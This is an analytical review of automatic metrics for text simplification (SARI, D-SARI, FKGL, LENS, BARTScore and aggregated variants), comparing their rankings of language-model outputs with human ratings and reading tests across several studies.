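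The highest possible SARI on ASSET is unknown, because finding it would mean searching every possible output, but it is certainly above GPT-4o's score. *PIAST* (2025) compares automatic prompt-search methods, two of which reached 50.21 and 52.26 on ASSET. The second result varied by 3.5 points between runs. These figures may not come from the same SARI program as the others, but they show that a better prompt can raise SARI by more than the gap between GPT-4o and Gemma. A search that selects prompts by SARI will also find some that raise the score without necessarily helping readers.

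### BLESS: 44 models in 2023

BLESS, a study by Kew and colleagues, covers models from 60 million to 176 billion parameters. Each model received three examples and was run three times with different random settings. BLESS does not report D-SARI or BARTScore, but it is useful for comparing SARI, FKGL and LENS because it covers many models.

The paper concludes that training matters more than size. One of its examples is Flan-T5, a family of open models that Google trained to follow instructions. On ASSET, SARI favours a middle-sized version, but LENS rises with every increase in size:

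| Flan-T5 version | Parameters | SARI | FKGL | LENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 million | 38.57 | 7.58 | 54.80 |
| Base | 220 million | 41.40 | 7.32 | 62.75 |
| Large | 770 million | 42.17 | 6.78 | 63.35 |
| XL | 3 billion | 41.07 | 7.16 | 64.74 |
| XXL | 11 billion | 41.75 | 7.27 | 66.08 |

Beyond the base version, the differences in SARI are small enough to be noise. The conclusion that extra size didn't help this family depends on using SARI, because LENS scores improved with each increase in size.

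A middling SARI score is weak evidence of quality, since even the weakest models can get one. On ASSET, T5-small-LM-adapt, an early model that wasn't trained to follow instructions, scored 33.89, and OpenAI's Ada-001 scored 33.97. The other metrics separated them widely. T5-small-LM-adapt had a LENS score of 14.56 and a BERTScore of 10.27, while Ada-001 had 56.41 and 81.76. Even repetitive or invented output can earn SARI points for deletion, because it leaves out n-grams that the editors also removed.

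Kew and colleagues treat the FKGL grade closest to the references' as the best. On ASSET, T5-small-LM-adapt has the lowest grade of all 44 models, 6.61, which is also the closest to the human references' 6.53. Aiming for the references' grade instead of the lowest one doesn't help when a bad output happens to have sentences and words of the right length.

SARI can also rank the same models differently on different collections. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest SARI of the language models on ASSET and Med-EASi, but on Newsela it scores 37.29, below the smallest Flan-T5 at 37.72. GPT-3.5-Turbo tended to paraphrase, and a paraphrase that matches one of ASSET's ten independent references may match none of Newsela's four.

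BLESS found that commercial models clearly outperformed open ones. In its manual check, reviewers accepted 87.5% of the commercial models' outputs and 58.6% of the open models', though the percentages imply that they checked only 32 commercial outputs. By 2025 the gap on ASSET was much smaller. Llama 3.1 scored two SARI points lower than GPT-4o but higher on LENS, and the two-billion-parameter Gemma scored within half a SARI point of Davinci-003.

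### Comparisons from 2026

The scores show the same kind of disagreement about newer models. In August 2026, Perstin and colleagues tested five models on OneStopEnglish, a collection of news articles that teachers rewrote at three levels for learners of English. Each model was given three similar articles with their simplifications as examples, and had to turn the advanced version of an article into an elementary one. The FKGL column shows the change from the source, so a larger drop means an easier text.

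| Model | SARI | LENS | Change in FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.84 | 70.72 | −5.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.78 | 72.38 | −4.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 42.51 | 64.93 | −7.83 |
| Sonar | 42.29 | 49.65 | −6.23 |
| Llama 3.2 | 28.53 | 35.92 | +2.38 |

Claude leads on SARI, GPT-4o-mini on LENS and Gemini on FKGL. Llama 3.2 is last on all three, as Gemma was on the Newsela articles. But the examples caused most of Llama's poor performance. Without them, its LENS of 72.64 was the best of the five models, though it was still last on SARI (34.31) and FKGL.

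Perstin and colleagues also compared a basic prompt with a stricter one that told the models to keep every fact and limit sentences to 12 to 15 words. The strict prompt raised SARI for all five models, by 0.2 to 4.3 points, and lowered LENS for all five, by 1.6 to 23.7. They adopted the strict prompt because it had the highest SARI, but they would have kept the basic one if they had selected by LENS.

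Competitions rank whole systems, not just models. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry that used Claude Sonnet 4 to simplify sentences from medical reviews. It scored 47.43 on SARI, the highest of the sentence-level entries. Condrey prompted the model to keep most of the original words, leave simple words alone and add no explanations.

The system wrote several candidates for each sentence and used a formula that imitates parts of SARI to choose one. Keeping the source's words counted for 40% of the formula and a suitable length for 25%. Another 15% depended on using words from a list of 40 that are common in the human summaries. Each of these rules makes the output more likely to share n-grams with the reference, so the result reflects how well the system anticipates the reference as much as Claude's ability to simplify. The ban on explanations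 could even harm readers who don't know a medical term.

Two January 2026 studies of small models show further disagreements between scores. *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification* found that large models had far higher SARI scores on ASSET than fine-tuned small ones, but that the small ones were competitive on Flesch Reading Ease, an older readability formula related to FKGL. *Simplify-This* found that fine-tuned models usually had the best SARI, while the prompts with the best LENS often made a model return more than half of the sentences unchanged. LENS can therefore give high scores to copied sentences. Copying is unlikely to explain Llama 3.1's lead on ASSET, because its outputs were more than four grades easier than the source.

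### Five models in Estonian

*Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models*, from October 2026, tested five models on 15 short Wikipedia articles. Each model simplified them in three ways: with a single prompt, in a sequence of steps that dealt with terms, structure and pronouns, and in the same sequence preceded by a step that wrote guidelines for the article. The averages over the five models, with D-SARI converted to a scale from 0 to 100, are:

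| Method | FKGL | D-SARI |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 9.5 | 27.9 |
| Sequence of steps | 10.0 | 26.1 |
| Sequence with guidelines | 10.8 | 17.1 |

In the paper's results, lower grades tended to come with higher D-SARI. Across the 15 combinations of model and method, the Spearman correlation between a low grade and a high D-SARI is 0.90, compared with −0.43 in Fang and colleagues' test. The paper's discussion states instead that lower grades often came with lower D-SARI, as one would expect if simpler texts lost more content.

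The guidelines probably account for much of this agreement. They often led the models to add long explanations, which D-SARI penalizes heavily, especially when the source and reference are both short. GPT-4.1's D-SARI score fell from 24.2 to 2.0 when it received guidelines, a drop that is hard to explain without an extreme penalty. The explanations may also have introduced longer words and sentences, which raise FKGL. FKGL's grade levels mean little for Estonian. The paper also describes D-SARI as an average of sentence scores, which isn't how Sun and colleagues defined it.

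Two native speakers rated three of the models on grammar, meaning and simplicity, using nine of the outputs from the sequence without guidelines:

| Model | FKGL | D-SARI | BERTScore | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.75 | 27.4 | 0.887 | 4.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.79 | 27.1 | 0.880 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.30 | 26.5 | 0.883 | 4.17 |

FKGL and D-SARI both rank Qwen just behind Gemini and ahead of Llama. The raters found Qwen's texts more confusing than the originals, with wrong case endings, invented facts and words that don't exist in Estonian. D-SARI penalizes an invented word no more than a good synonym missing from the reference, and FKGL doesn't penalize it at all if it is short. BERTScore put the three models in the right order, but only 0.003 separated Qwen from Llama. Nine texts are a small sample, though a difference of 2.4 points on a five-point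 scale is hard to attribute to chance.

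## Which scores agree with human readers

The validations of SARI in 2016 and D-SARI in 2021 used older systems, which often produced ungrammatical or false text. Later studies have compared some of the scores with people's judgements of language model outputs, which are usually fluent and often good. SARI has the most evidence of this kind. The main evidence for BARTScore is a comparison of only six systems.

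### Six systems rated on 30 documents

Fang and colleagues asked six graduate students, all non-native English speakers, to rate simplifications of 30 documents from 1 to 5 for simplicity, faithfulness and coherence, and to choose the simplifications they liked best. Two of the systems were GPT-4 with a single prompt and the fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The other four were versions of AgentSimp, which gives copies of GPT-4 different roles. The copies edit each passage one after another in the pipeline versions and at the same time in the parallel versions, where another copy merges the results. The direct versions then join all the passages in one step, and the iterative versions join them two at a time.

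The automatic scores in this table come from the 200 Newsela articles, and the ratings from the 30 documents:

| System | SARI | D-SARI | BARTScore | FKGL | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Coherence | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 37.20 | 27.98 | −2.84 | 5.29 | 3.68 | 3.13 | 3.52 | 2 |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 33.61 | 22.67 | −2.78 | 7.58 | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.48 | 3 |
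| AgentSimp, pipeline, direct | 40.37 | 28.85 | −2.76 | 8.16 | 4.61 | 4.17 | 4.36 | 8 |
| AgentSimp, pipeline, iterative | 41.58 | 30.72 | −2.53 | 8.42 | 4.28 | 4.53 | 3.78 | 6 |
| AgentSimp, parallel, direct | 39.78 | 27.49 | −2.68 | 8.83 | 4.25 | 3.82 | 4.21 | 7 |
| AgentSimp, parallel, iterative | 40.53 | 28.22 | −2.42 | 8.96 | 4.39 | 4.36 | 3.85 | 4 |

The paper doesn't correlate the two sets of numbers, but the calculation is short. BARTScore and the faithfulness ratings both put GPT-4 fifth and Mistral sixth, and they differ by one place for each version of AgentSimp. The squared differences add up to 4, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 4/35 = 0.89. The other correlations, with FKGL reversed so that a lower grade counts as better, are:

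| Score | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Coherence | Times preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| D-SARI | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| BARTScore | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| FKGL, reversed | −0.54 | −0.71 | −0.54 | −0.49 |

BARTScore tracks faithfulness better than simplicity, as its design would suggest. SARI does too, which is more surprising because it was designed to measure simplification. But the raters' rankings for simplicity and faithfulness correlate at 0.71, so a score that tracks one will also seem to track the other. With six systems, random rankings would produce a correlation of 0.89 or stronger, positive or negative, about 3% of the time, and one of 0.77 or stronger about 10% of the time.

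FKGL ranks the systems in almost the opposite order from human readers. Mistral has the lowest grade by more than two years of schooling, but its simplicity rating is nearly a point below that of the best AgentSimp version. Fang and colleagues suggest that the explanations of technical terms and metaphors AgentSimp adds raise its grade level while helping the reader. In a separate check of 160 paragraphs, people found higher rates of insufficient simplification for GPT-4 (12.4%) than for the direct pipeline version (0.8%), although GPT-4 has the lower FKGL grade.

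### What happens among similar systems

All four versions of AgentSimp beat GPT-4 and Mistral on every human rating and on SARI and BARTScore. Much of the agreement in the table comes from this gap. Among the AgentSimp versions alone, the correlation with human ratings of simplicity drops to 0.2 for SARI, 0.4 for D-SARI and −0.2 for BARTScore, while it rises to 0.4 for FKGL.

SARI still ranks the four versions in the same order as the faithfulness ratings, while BARTScore ranks them in the reverse order of the readers' preferences. According to Fang and colleagues, the iterative versions keep more of the original information. They got higher ratings for faithfulness but lower ones for coherence. Readers preferred the direct version in both the pipeline and the parallel pair, but the iterative one scored higher on SARI, D-SARI and BARTScore. Only 25 choices separate these four systems, so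 the pattern could be chance. But it fits what the scores measure, since none of the three directly measures whether a long text is coherent.

The scores and the ratings also cover different texts, which is a problem for every correlation here. Some of the 30 documents came from GuoFeng, a collection of web novels, but the paper doesn't say how many. The novels average 1,758 words, compared with 1,103 for the news articles, and contain more metaphors. A system that does well on news might do worse on fiction. AgentSimp's developers also ran the evaluation, and they acknowledge that it had too few raters, with too little variety in their backgrounds.

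### GPT-4o against human simplifications

In a different kind of test, Qiang and colleagues had three graduate students compare GPT-4o's simplifications with human ones. The students, also non-native speakers, saw the source and decided which version was better on each quality. The table shows how many times out of 100 they chose GPT-4o, averaged over the three:

| Quality | Newsela articles | ASSET sentences |
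|---|---|---|
| Overall | 63.7 | 59.3 |
| Simplicity | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| Faithfulness | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| Coherence | 59.3 | 55.3 |

With 100 items, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, so GPT-4o's overall lead on articles is probably real, but the faithfulness result is close to a tie. The human advantage in simplicity on sentences could also be due to chance.

The result for articles depends on which of Newsela's four human versions the students saw, which the paper doesn't specify. If they often compared GPT-4o's output with a version for older pupils, GPT-4o would win on simplicity because the editor had intended a harder text.

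On sentences, FKGL matches the students' judgments of simplicity: it rates GPT-4o's outputs as harder to read, on average, than ASSET's human versions. On articles, the comparison is unclear because GPT-4o's average grade of 5.46 falls between two averages for the editors' versions, 4.93 in the test set that Cripwell and colleagues used and 6.87 for the longer articles in the *Progressive* paper. SARI ranks GPT-4o above the human versions on ASSET, as the students did overall.

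This was possible with SARI only because ASSET has ten references for each sentence. With a single reference, no output can outscore the reference, even if it is better. Qiang and colleagues conclude that scores based on human references can no longer measure the best models properly. The same objection applies to D-SARI, and to BARTScore when it compares outputs with references.

### Counting errors sentence by sentence

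Wu and Arase (2024), in *An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification*, had people mark specific errors, because a preference between two texts doesn't show what was wrong with the losing one. They defined seven error types. An earlier scheme with 21 had led to low agreement. Three advanced learners of English marked the errors, then met for eight sessions of about three hours each to settle their disagreements.

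The study first compared GPT-4 with Control-T5, a smaller model trained specifically for simplification and previously the best on two standard test sets. Each system simplified 900 sentences, 300 each from TurkCorpus, ASSET and Newsela:

| Type of error | GPT-4 | Control-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder word or phrase | 100 | 4 |
| Harder sentence structure | 8 | 15 |
| Wording that changes the meaning | 75 | 176 |
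| Structure that changes the meaning | 8 | 15 |
| Pronoun or vague phrase in place of an important name | 14 | 104 |
| Repetition | 0 | 7 |
| Invented content | 10 | 43 |
| All errors | 215 | 364 |
| Outputs with at least one error | 182 | 329 |

GPT-4's most common fault was to replace an easy word with a harder one. In a sentence about the "only" female entertainer "allowed" to perform in Saudi Arabia, it wrote "sole" and "permitted". The change to "sole" would by itself lower the FKGL grade, because "sole" has one syllable and "only" has two. Control-T5 often removed names, as when it replaced "President Barack Obama" with "he". That change replaces three words totaling eight syllables with a single one-syllable word, so it also lowers the FKGL grade, even though the reader no longer knows who the sentence is about.

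A 2025 version of the study added two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.2-3B. It also added SimPA, a set of sentences from public administration. Qwen made fewer errors than GPT-4, and both made fewer than Llama. But Qwen, like GPT-4, had trouble choosing easier words.

### Scores that separate bad from good, but not good from better

Wu and Arase also collected ratings of fluency, meaning and simplicity for both original systems' outputs on all 1,795 test sentences. They counted an output as high quality if at least two of the three raters gave it the top mark on each criterion. The sizes of their balanced samples imply that 271 of GPT-4's outputs and 1,244 of Control-T5's did not meet this standard.

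They then measured how well LENS and BERTScore separate the two groups, using a correlation between a yes-or-no label and a number, where 0 means no relation:

| Score | Control-T5, all outputs | Control-T5, without Newsela | GPT-4, all outputs | GPT-4, without Newsela |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

BERTScore works well for Control-T5 mainly because of Newsela, where the system often deleted half of a sentence. For GPT-4, both LENS and BERTScore are almost useless. Bad GPT-4 outputs are rare, which could limit the correlations, but they rose only to 0.11 for LENS and 0.20 for BERTScore when Wu and Arase compared equal numbers of good and bad outputs. Neither score reliably identified the outputs with marked errors.

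For SARI and FKGL, the study compares only averages over whole test sets. An asterisk marks a statistically significant advantage:

| Test set | System | SARI | FKGL | Rating: meaning (1–3) | Rating: simplicity (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurkCorpus | GPT-4 | 42.9 | 8.3 | 2.90 | 2.79 |
| TurkCorpus | Control-T5 | 43.7 | 5.8* | 2.43 | 2.87 |
| ASSET | GPT-4 | 47.3* | 7.6 | 2.88 | 2.69 |
| ASSET | Control-T5 | 44.9 | 6.3* | 2.41 | 2.91 |
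| Newsela | GPT-4 | 41.4* | 5.7 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| Newsela | Control-T5 | 38.6 | 4.2* | 1.16 | 2.97 |

Control-T5 gets better FKGL scores and simplicity ratings than GPT-4 on all three sets. GPT-4 gets better SARI scores on two of the three, which matches the raters' overall view. Wu and Arase conclude that SARI agrees with human judgement at this level, but their conclusion rests on three comparisons between two systems, both of which they had tuned using SARI.

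The size of SARI's gaps is also misleading. GPT-4 leads by 2.4 SARI points on ASSET and 2.8 on Newsela, but its lead in human ratings of meaning is 0.47 on ASSET and 1.50 on Newsela, on a scale only two points wide. A difference of two or three SARI points can therefore accompany either a modest or a severe loss of meaning.

Newsela's references partly explain this. The raters gave them 1.67 for meaning, compared with 2.66 for GPT-4, so a system that loses information can still resemble them. The references may be better than this rating suggests, since an editor can move a detail into a neighbouring sentence that the raters didn't see. Whether the editor moved the detail or dropped it, SARI would penalize a system for keeping it in place.

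### Adapting sentence scores to documents

Maddela and Alva-Manchego adapted sentence scores to longer texts and marked the adapted versions with the prefix "Agg-", for aggregated. A model first estimates how similar each source sentence is to each sentence of the output and the reference. The method then links every pair with a similarity above 0.5, collects linked sentences into groups, scores each group as if it were one sentence, and averages the results.

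Suppose a source has two sentences. The first says that a committee postponed a decision because evidence was missing, and the second gives the date of its next meeting. The output splits the first sentence in two and keeps the second, while the reference simplifies each into a single sentence. The first group contains one source sentence, two output sentences and one reference sentence, and the second group contains one of each. If SARI is 40 for the first group and 60 for the second, Agg-SARI is 50.

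With grouping, a word added in the first paragraph doesn't earn credit just because the reference uses it in the last. Grouping also helps with LENS, whose underlying model accepts only a limited amount of text. But the average weights each group equally, so a minor detail can count as much as the article's main point.

They compared the scores with three sets of human judgements. The first has 120 comparisons in which people chose the more readable of two simplified medical abstracts. The abstracts came from GPT-4 and four BART-based systems. The second is Sun and colleagues' ratings of Wikipedia articles. In the third, people read news stories simplified by ChatGPT and older systems, and answered questions about the original content.

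| Score | Readability, medical | Simplicity, Wikipedia | Meaning, Wikipedia | Correct answers, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | −0.083 | 0.386 | −0.023 | 0.150 |
| D-SARI | −0.017 | 0.414 | −0.138 | 0.068 |
| LENS | 0.383 | 0.461 | −0.114 | 0.196 |
| Agg-SARI | 0.000 | 0.498 | 0.067 | 0.172 |
| Agg-LENS | 0.433 | 0.506 | −0.003 | 0.360 |
| Agg-BERTScore | 0.167 | 0.498 | 0.418 | 0.366 |

The medical column shows the number of pairs that a score ranks as people did, minus the number it ranks the other way, divided by the total number of pairs. SARI's −0.083 means that it agreed with the readers on 55 pairs and disagreed on 65. D-SARI agreed on 59 and disagreed on 61, so neither score did better than chance. LENS agreed on 83 of the 120 pairs and Agg-LENS on 86.

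The reading test is especially useful because it measures what people understood rather than their opinion of the text. D-SARI barely predicts whether readers could answer the questions, with a correlation of 0.068. Its penalties seem to make it worse than SARI here, as they did for the Wikipedia ratings of meaning.

On the medical abstracts, LENS agreed best with readers when the source had fewer than 200 tokens, and less well on longer ones. Above 200 tokens, Agg-LENS agreed with readers better than both LENS and D-SARI did. The average Newsela article is several times longer than 200 tokens, so a good result for LENS on sentences is little reason to trust it on whole articles.

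Maddela and Alva-Manchego did not test BARTScore or FKGL, and Wu and Arase did not test BARTScore or D-SARI. BARTScore's strong results on summaries do not establish how well it works for simplifications.

### Agg-SARI as an alternative to D-SARI

In the same study's test with damaged ChatGPT outputs, SARI was good at noticing missing sentences and D-SARI at noticing added ones. Agg-SARI did well at both. The table shows how often each score ranked the damaged version below the original:

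| Change to the text | SARI | D-SARI | Agg-SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 20% of sentences removed | 88% | 43% | 80% |
| Two sentences added from the same article | 45% | 88% | 88% |
| Two sentences added from another article | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| Words out of order in 20% of sentences | 82% | 83% | 78% |
| 20% of sentences out of order | 82% | 82% | 92% |
| Near-copy of the source | 43% | 60% | 63% |

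Agg-SARI gets these results without any length penalty. An added sentence with no close match in the source forms a separate group, which probably scores low and reduces the average. Agg-SARI has a higher correlation than D-SARI in every column of the table of human judgements, although it does no better than chance on medical abstracts. On this evidence, Agg-SARI is the better choice for a researcher who wants a SARI score for documents.

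Maddela and Alva-Manchego recommend Agg-LENS for readability and fluency, and Agg-BERTScore for meaning. They left elaboration out of their study, so these results don't show how the scores treat a helpful explanation that isn't in the source.

### The case for two separate scores

Recommending different scores for different qualities fits an argument that Cripwell and colleagues made in 2024. If one score covers both simplicity and meaning, a middling result could come from changing the text too little or from losing too much of its meaning, and a researcher can't tell which to correct.

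To test this, they compared four systems trained on Newsela, three of which plan an operation for each sentence before rewriting it. Their measures of meaning preservation included QAFactEval, which generates questions from one text and checks whether the other gives the same answers. To measure simplicity, they used a model that estimates each sentence's reading level on Newsela's scale from 0 to 4. They averaged these estimates over the document and measured the distance from the level they had requested. If the target is 3 and the sentences average 2.8, the error is 0.2. Unlike FKGL, this measure doesn't always reward easier text, and it needs no reference.

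On Newsela, the system without a plan kept the meaning best but scored worst on simplicity. The professional editors' own versions came closest to the requested reading levels, but they scored only 3.39 on QAFactEval, which measures how well the meaning is kept. All four systems scored higher, between 3.47 and 3.61.

The weakness of this approach is that each separate score must also be valid. Cripwell and colleagues ran the systems on Wikipedia articles too, and asked people whether the output for each of 250 paragraphs was consistent with the source and simpler than it:

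| System | QAFactEval | Judged consistent | FKGL | Judged simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, one sentence at a time | 2.62 | 73.2% | 4.72 | 82.0% |
| Plan, one sentence at a time with document context | 2.48 | 76.0% | 4.58 | 76.4% |
| Plan, one paragraph at a time | 2.79 | 68.4% | 5.02 | 76.0% |
| No plan, one paragraph at a time | 2.71 | 63.2% | 4.92 | 66.4% |

People judged the second system the most consistent with the source, but QAFactEval ranks it last. FKGL matches human judgments of simplicity more closely, placing each system within one rank of where people put it. The comparison is rough because the automatic scores cover whole articles, while people saw single paragraphs. The system without a plan sometimes deleted an entire paragraph, which would have affected the human ratings more than a score for the whole article.

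Yamashita, Tanaka and colleagues divide the task further in *Evaluation of Document-Level Text Simplification in Japanese*. Their guidelines for rating 1,128 pairs of documents have four criteria: necessity, sufficiency, sentence-level simplicity and document-level simplicity. A text of easy sentences in a confusing order could then get a high mark for sentence-level simplicity and a low mark for document-level simplicity. None of the four automatic scores can express this difference.

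### The case for one number

When one system is simpler and another more faithful, separate scores for simplicity and faithfulness can't by themselves show which is best. Automatic tuning has to make that choice many times, so it needs a way to put the candidates in a single order. Xu and colleagues designed SARI for a program that had to compare hundreds of thousands of candidates, and Wu and Arase used it to choose among 15 prompts for GPT-4.

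A researcher can still measure the qualities separately and then choose explicitly how to combine them. The result depends on that choice. In the Wikipedia test, the first system has the highest average of the two human judgements, 77.6% against 76.2% for the second. If a publisher required at least 75% of paragraphs to be consistent with the source, only the second would qualify. SARI also involves such a choice, but it is less visible. The score gives equal weight to adding, keeping and deleting words, and no separate weight to meaning.

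Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for using a single overall rating in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings*. They argue that fluency ratings add little now that strong models rarely write ungrammatical text. The ratings Wu and Arase collected support this, since both systems averaged at least 2.98 out of 3 for fluency on every test set.

Liu and colleagues also report that language models used as judges agree with one another only slightly more on an overall rating (0.657, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on meaning (0.650) or simplicity (0.640). Their agreement on fluency was slightly higher still, at 0.672. This is weak support for replacing separate ratings with an overall one, which doesn't show raters' reasons even when they agree.

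### Problems with the human ratings

We can't expect a score to match human ratings closely if the raters disagree with each other. Liu and colleagues measured agreement in two widely used collections of ratings. They used the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when individual raters hardly agree and 1 when they agree fully. For Newsela sentences, the correlation was 0.213 for meaning, 0.153 for fluency and 0.054 for simplicity. For SimpEval2022, a newer set that includes outputs from GPT-3.5, it was 0.228. Averaging several ratings reduces the noise, but most collections have only a few raters for each text.

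They suggest that vague instructions are partly to blame, because some studies let each rater decide what "simple" means. Readers also differ in what they already know, and someone unfamiliar with a subject may not notice that an easy-to-read sentence about it is wrong.

The rated texts are often out of date. Alva-Manchego and colleagues collected ratings for 600 outputs from six older systems. One output reads ", the stylebook is updated." A score can correlate well with human ratings on such a collection by detecting broken sentences, which is little help in choosing between two current models.

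As an alternative, Liu and colleagues used 260 difficult sentences, each simplified by four Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that larger models simplify better. Three specialists in language processing rated 80 of the outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. As they had assumed, the average rating rose with model size, from 0.371 for the smallest model to 0.808 for the largest. Agreement between raters was 0.671, far higher than in the older collections.

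Clearer instructions probably contributed to this, but so did the choice of models. Choosing between two strong models is harder than agreeing that a one-billion-parameter model did worse than one 70 times its size. The two largest models were much closer, at 0.754 and 0.808. The new collection therefore mostly tests whether a score can detect large differences, which Wu and Arase had already found to be easier.

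### Language models as judges

Some researchers now ask language models to rate simplifications directly. Maddela and Alva-Manchego included such a judge, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, in their tests. It read the source and the output, without a reference, and rated one quality at a time. Its correlations were higher than those of SARI and D-SARI on all three sets of human judgements:

| Judgement | Llama 3 as judge | SARI | D-SARI |
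|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, medical | 0.117 | −0.083 | −0.017 |
| Simplicity, Wikipedia | 0.452 | 0.386 | 0.414 |
| Meaning, Wikipedia | 0.416 | −0.023 | −0.138 |
| Correct answers, news | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.068 |

The Llama judge's advantage is largest for meaning, where SARI and D-SARI correlate slightly negatively with human ratings. For simplicity the judge is only a little ahead, and on medical abstracts LENS did much better than Llama. The judge is a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better.

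Liu and colleagues averaged the ratings of a panel of seven larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The panel consistently rated the outputs of larger Llama models higher, while established scores often did not. The panel included no Llama models, so no judge rated output from its own model family. Agreement among the judges was 0.619, close to that among the human specialists.

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake, such as favoring a certain style, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with readers. Yamashita and colleagues make this comparison with their Japanese ratings, using judges that include GPT models. A reading test like the one for news stories would be a stronger check, because it would show whether the texts a judge rates highest are also the ones people understand.
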